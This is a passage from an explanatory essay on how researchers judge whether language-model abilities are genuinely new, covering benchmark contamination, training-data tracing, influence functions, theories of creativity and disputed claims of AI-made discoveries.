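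A new circuit is the easiest kind of change to call a new ability. Before training, the clock network had random parameters and no method of adding. Afterwards it had a method that worked on pairs it had never seen. This capability was new to the network, even though the trigonometry it uses was already known to humans. It is hard to date the change because the circuit forms gradually over thousands of steps, with no single step at which it first appears.

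A new link between existing parts of a network should usually count as something new too. Some of the networks that failed two-step questions computed the intermediate answer in their lower layers but couldn't use it in the upper ones. Training that connects the two stages gives such a network something it lacked, even if each stage already worked separately.

Triggers are harder to classify because some are simple and others are not. If a short instruction or one fixed pattern of activations is enough to bring out step-by-step reasoning, the model could already reason, and training elicited that ability by making the model use it by default. But knowing when to abandon a line of argument requires judging the argument. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, the trigger was an entire trained model, and they did not show that anything simpler would work. A trigger that has to recognise a wrong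 step in an unfamiliar proof may be as complicated as the operation it sets off, and there is no good reason to count only the operation as a capability.

Researchers can therefore measure how simple a trigger can be and still work. They could test this on Yuan and colleagues' model, which had memorised what each string function did but ignored the nesting when it had to combine them. If one fixed steering pattern made the model apply the functions in order, reinforcement learning probably restored a habit. If only a pattern that changed with each problem worked, the training more likely taught the model something about how to combine functions.

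## Tracing an ability to the training data and to prior human work

A researcher who finds a circuit for addition inside a network learns how the model adds, but not whether the training text explained that method or whether anyone had used it before. To find out, she has to compare the method with the training data and with earlier human work.

### Rogers's challenge

In *A sanity check on emergent properties*, the summary of a 2023 talk, Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen argues that if emergence means generalising beyond the training data, we "have not in fact established the existence of any such properties" in language models. She adds that researchers don't have the methods to establish it either.

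Some researchers call an ability emergent if the model picked it up in pretraining, but Rogers and Luccioni (2023) argue in *Position* that "learned" is a sufficient word for this. They think Wei's definition may amount to the same thing, because if the training text resembles the test, a larger model will do better just by having more room to learn from that text.

People have also called abilities emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for them. Krakauer and colleagues list numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning as examples. Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not explicitly trained" has two meanings. It could mean that the developers didn't know the relevant examples were in the data, in which case training is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible chess moves, but the web is full of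 chess games. Or it could mean that the data contained nothing the model could have based its answers on. Only the second would be a surprising discovery, and proving it would require searching the training data, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models. Even with open data, Rogers and Luccioni saw no method for working out how much evidence, and of which kinds, an answer was based on.

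Fresh test questions don't solve the problem, because they can closely resemble old ones. Rogers and Luccioni cite a study of three popular question-answering tests in which about 30 per cent of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training set. A question may also have reached the developer privately. Thousands of researchers typed their hardest test cases into OpenAI's paid service, and until early 2023 OpenAI could by default use what they typed.

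The argument reasonably puts the burden of proof on whoever claims novelty, but a lack of proof doesn't show that the abilities come from near-copies. The argument also depends on what counts as a basis for an answer. If any helpful text counts, no trained ability can ever count as new, because an untrained network can't do anything. The claim is then true of every trained ability and doesn't distinguish between them. If only the same question counts, the clock arithmetic network is already a counterexample, since it correctly added pairs that were missing from its training in either order. The claim is most interesting if the basis is the same method applied to other cases. Researchers can investigate that, and their methods have improved since 2023.

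### Searching for the test questions

The simplest check is to search the training text for the test questions. GPT-3's developers searched for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from their test and found 17. Copying those 17 can't explain the largest model's score of 80 per cent. The search was rough, but the model's mistakes also suggest that it was calculating, since it often failed to carry a one.

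Most developers use a looser version of this check. They look for any stretch of text that a test question shares with the training data, such as 13 words in a row for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. This method misses test questions that appear in the training data in reworded form.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these checks miss. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1 per cent of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", which are training items that teach what a test item requires in different words. They first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They then had a language model judge the closest matches. By this method, every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, had at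 least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The standard checks would have removed very few of the duplicates:

| Check | CodeForces duplicates caught | MBPP duplicates caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's (13 words in a row) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4's (50 characters in a row) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

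Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and their judge missed many real duplicates. But the judge examined a hundred candidates for each problem, and in their hand-checked sample it accepted up to 5.5 per cent of the pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, if the errors were independent, 99.7 per cent of problems would get at least one false match. A second, stronger model reviewed the accepted pairs, so the real error rate is lower, but it could still have inflated the CodeForces figure. The MBPP figure is safer, because the judge accepted about 40 per cent of a sample of close matches.

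Their definition of a duplicate is also broad enough to include a training item that poses a more general problem or supplies the idea needed to solve the test item. One MBPP problem asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list, and the duplicate is a different program that does the same thing. Any good programming textbook would contain such duplicates. Finding a duplicate in the training data shows that the method was there, but not that the model copied its answer.

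Spiesberger and colleagues then tested the effect of training on duplicates. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, but accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28 per cent. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved on unseen puzzles of the same type but not on related ones. Training on texts that were merely similar to the puzzles made little difference.

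The detective puzzles are a poor control, since the model was close to guessing on them both before and after the training. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised the score on another programming test from 55 to 67 per cent, so the generalisation from MBPP was less shallow. Some of the MuSR gain may be due to the worked solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the training puzzles. Solutions from a better teacher model produced larger gains.

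Exact copies of test questions can also get into training data. At least 49.5 per cent of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected this. Outsiders could find the error because the data were public, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is worse than models whose data they can't search.

### Matching an answer to its sources

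One can also start from a model's answer, rather than from the test, and search for its words in the training data. This is possible for few models. According to *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), only the OLMo and Pythia models came with pretraining data that were both fully open and indexed for searching.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in about four and a half seconds. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for a phrase, the system looks up where the phrase would go in the index and checks the entries on either side. It then keeps the matches made of the rarest words and shows the documents they came from.

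An OLMo model correctly solved a 2024 AIME problem that required counting the ways to choose 4 things from 10. The line in which it calculated that there are 210 ways appears word for word in its post-training data. This shows that the model had trained on that calculation, but anyone who solved the problem correctly might write the same line. The match also covers only one step and doesn't show whether the rest of the solution has a source. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer.

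The lack of a match also proves little, because a program can look new when only its variable names have changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so the system finds only short fragments that many programs share and no longer ranks the true source first.

Some researchers use the same kind of matching to measure creativity. They count how many of a text's short word sequences, or n-grams, are absent from a large collection of writing, so a string of random words would score very high. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared this measure with 8,618 judgements by expert writers. The experts were more likely to find an expression creative if its word sequences were more unusual, but about 91 per cent of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty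 were not judged creative. In text from open-source language models, the more unusual expressions also tended to fit their context less well.

### Which documents made a difference

A better test of where an ability came from is to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answers change. Nobody can afford to do this for each of billions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function:

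$$\text{influence}(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer being explained. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if document x counted slightly more in training. Multiplying it by the slope of f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters, and so how sharply a shift would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too big to calculate exactly.

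Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an approximation of this formula on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they chose 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 that required simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answer to each question and searched the 500 most influential for the answer.

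Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model, but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found 30 per cent and none. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope, with a formula or a computer program, and at least one was in the larger model's top 100 for all 20 slope questions. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents. They conclude that the models had learned procedures from text that demonstrates them, and were not looking up answers.

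An answer can't be influential if it isn't among the documents searched, so Ruis and colleagues looked for the missing answers lower in the rankings. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the answer to at least one step in a document ranked below the top 500, which supports their conclusion for arithmetic. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps this way in total, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is much weaker evidence. The evidence for those tasks comes mainly from the documents that the questions share.

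The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample might have contained the answers, though they think this unlikely for sums this simple. They left out the fine-tuning data, which could have included worked mathematics.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) could check such estimates because their models were small enough to retrain. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and invented arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The larger model still solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none.

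To find out which text had made this possible, they went back to a checkpoint that solved 17 of the 200 and continued training with one type of material removed:

| Material removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

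The ability was new relative to the data in one sense, because no training problem had the operations in that order. It also depended completely on worked examples of the opposite order. But the zero result without them may exaggerate their importance, because they had the same layout as the test. Without them, the model may have lacked practice with the layout as well as the mathematics.

Lee and colleagues also tested the predictions of a more exact relative of the influence function by removing sets of training passages and retraining. The predictions were good over stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model, with rank correlations of at least 0.86, but little better than chance over the smaller model's entire training run. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the ranking of individual passages changed almost completely, while the ranking of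 types of material stayed much the same. The document that most influenced a model's ability to add may therefore differ with every training run. This makes Ruis and colleagues' conclusion about kinds of documents more trustworthy than any individual ranking behind it.

Adding text to the training data is another way to test its effect, and two papers suggest that a small amount of text demonstrating a method can have a large effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes retraining OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model, after replacing 0.09 per cent of its data with artificial school mathematics problems. The new model solved problems harder than any in the added text, which contained none of the solutions to the test problems. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes training a small Olmo model on web pages about mathematics with some worked reasoning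 mixed in. When worked reasoning made up a tenth of the text, the model's loss on school problems fell significantly, to 1.613. Doubling that share lowered the loss only to 1.608.

These experiments partly answer Rogers. When the training data are known and the model is small, researchers can now show that an ability depends on demonstrations of a method and still extends to cases missing from the data. They can't yet do this for the models people make the boldest claims about, because the training data are secret and nobody outside the companies that built them could afford to retrain them.

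### New to the individual and new in history

An answer may be missing from a model's training data even though someone has already thought of it. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of new idea. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem without help has been psychologically creative but not historically creative, because others proved it thousands of years ago. For Boden, a creative idea also has to be surprising and valuable, so a string of random words doesn't qualify.

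She also described three ways in which people arrive at new ideas. In combinational creativity, they put familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a poet compares two things that nobody has compared before. In exploratory creativity, they work within an accepted set of rules and find something nobody had noticed, such as a new chess opening. In transformational creativity, they change the rules, which allows ideas that were previously impossible. Geometers did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that other geometries were consistent.

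The two distinctions are independent, since a child can make a combination that is new only to her. Whether an idea counts as exploring or transforming depends on which rules one has in mind. Non-Euclidean geometry, for example, broke Euclid's rules but kept the ordinary rules of logic.

### Claims of discovery

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which of them are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025). He marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions. Weil deleted his post.

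GPT-5 found solutions that other people had already published, so the answers were not new in history, and it had not combined known methods to get them. The search was still useful because a solution can be hard to find if its author stated the problem differently or solved it in passing. The mistake was to treat a problem's status on one list as a fact about all of mathematics, and Bloom caught it quickly because he knew what his label meant.

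An older case is better supported. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) looked for large cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. In the eight-dimensional version, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and the largest previously known set had 496 points. Their system, FunSearch, had a language model write short programs that build such sets. A separate program scored the results, and the best programs went back into the prompt for the model to improve. After about a million attempts, FunSearch produced a set of 512 points.

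The result was easy to confirm as both correct and new, because a computer can check that no three of the 512 points are in a line, and mathematicians had kept records of the largest known sets. In Boden's terms this was exploratory creativity, because the rules of the problem did not change. The language model proposed programs made of ordinary instructions, and the scorer discarded nearly all of them, so the credit belongs to the whole system.

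Unpublished earlier work makes it harder to settle what was new. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Researchers in Copenhagen objected, saying that they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

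Resolving this dispute would require comparing Claude's responses with the Copenhagen group's dated records and its members' prompts. A search of published papers would miss anything that only the group knew. If the main idea was already in the prompt, Claude's answer was not new even relative to its input. But if Claude connected findings that the group had not connected, it may have made a new combination of their work. Anthropic's claim that Claude "helped" fits either case. The dispute also illustrates Rogers and Luccioni's worry about material that reaches a model privately.

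In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and search the literature. As Bloom's list showed, that search can be difficult even for a specialist, and here it has to cover hundreds of results.

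The work will be easier for some manuscripts than for others. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. Since the 1890s mathematicians have proved that it never equals zero in gradually larger regions. If the manuscript's region extends beyond every published one, the theorem is new, and specialists can check that by comparing formulas. They would have to read the proof to judge whether the method is also new, because a larger region can come from a new idea or from a more careful calculation with an old one.

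### Are human discoveries recombinations too?

People who doubt that models discover anything often say that models only recombine what humans have written. The usual reply is that humans also recombine earlier work. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on Ken Ribet's earlier result that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Wiles proved enough of that conjecture using some tools developed by others. His proof was still new, so recombining old material doesn't stop a result from being new.

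The reply refutes the argument that an answer can't be new because its parts are old. By that standard, Wiles's proof would be no newer than a copy of it. But the reply doesn't show that any particular answer from a model is new. Showing that still requires a search of the training data or the literature. The reply also doesn't show that models recombine ideas as well as people do.

People and models might differ in how they choose what to combine. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Method* (1908) that anyone can make new combinations, but most are worthless, and invention consists in choosing the few that are useful. FunSearch needed far fewer attempts than blind search would have, about a million, so its language model did some of the filtering, but its scorer also did a great deal. To compare it fairly with a mathematician, we would need to know how many failed attempts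 each made and who or what recognised the success.

Rogers and Luccioni argue that a language model, unlike a program that plays chess or Go, depends on what people have written, so that "computation can only take us as far as the data goes". That is a fair description of pretraining. It fits less well when a model gets feedback from a proof checker or program tests on which of its attempts succeeded, because that information was not in the text. The limit still applies to facts about nature that no one has observed.

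The reply is weakest for transformational creativity. Even if most human discoveries recombine old ideas within accepted rules, people have sometimes changed the rules, and the cap set result is no evidence that a model can. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on. If the model succeeded and no later text had slipped into its training data, that would be very strong evidence, because the theory would be new relative to both that data and everything people had published by 1911.
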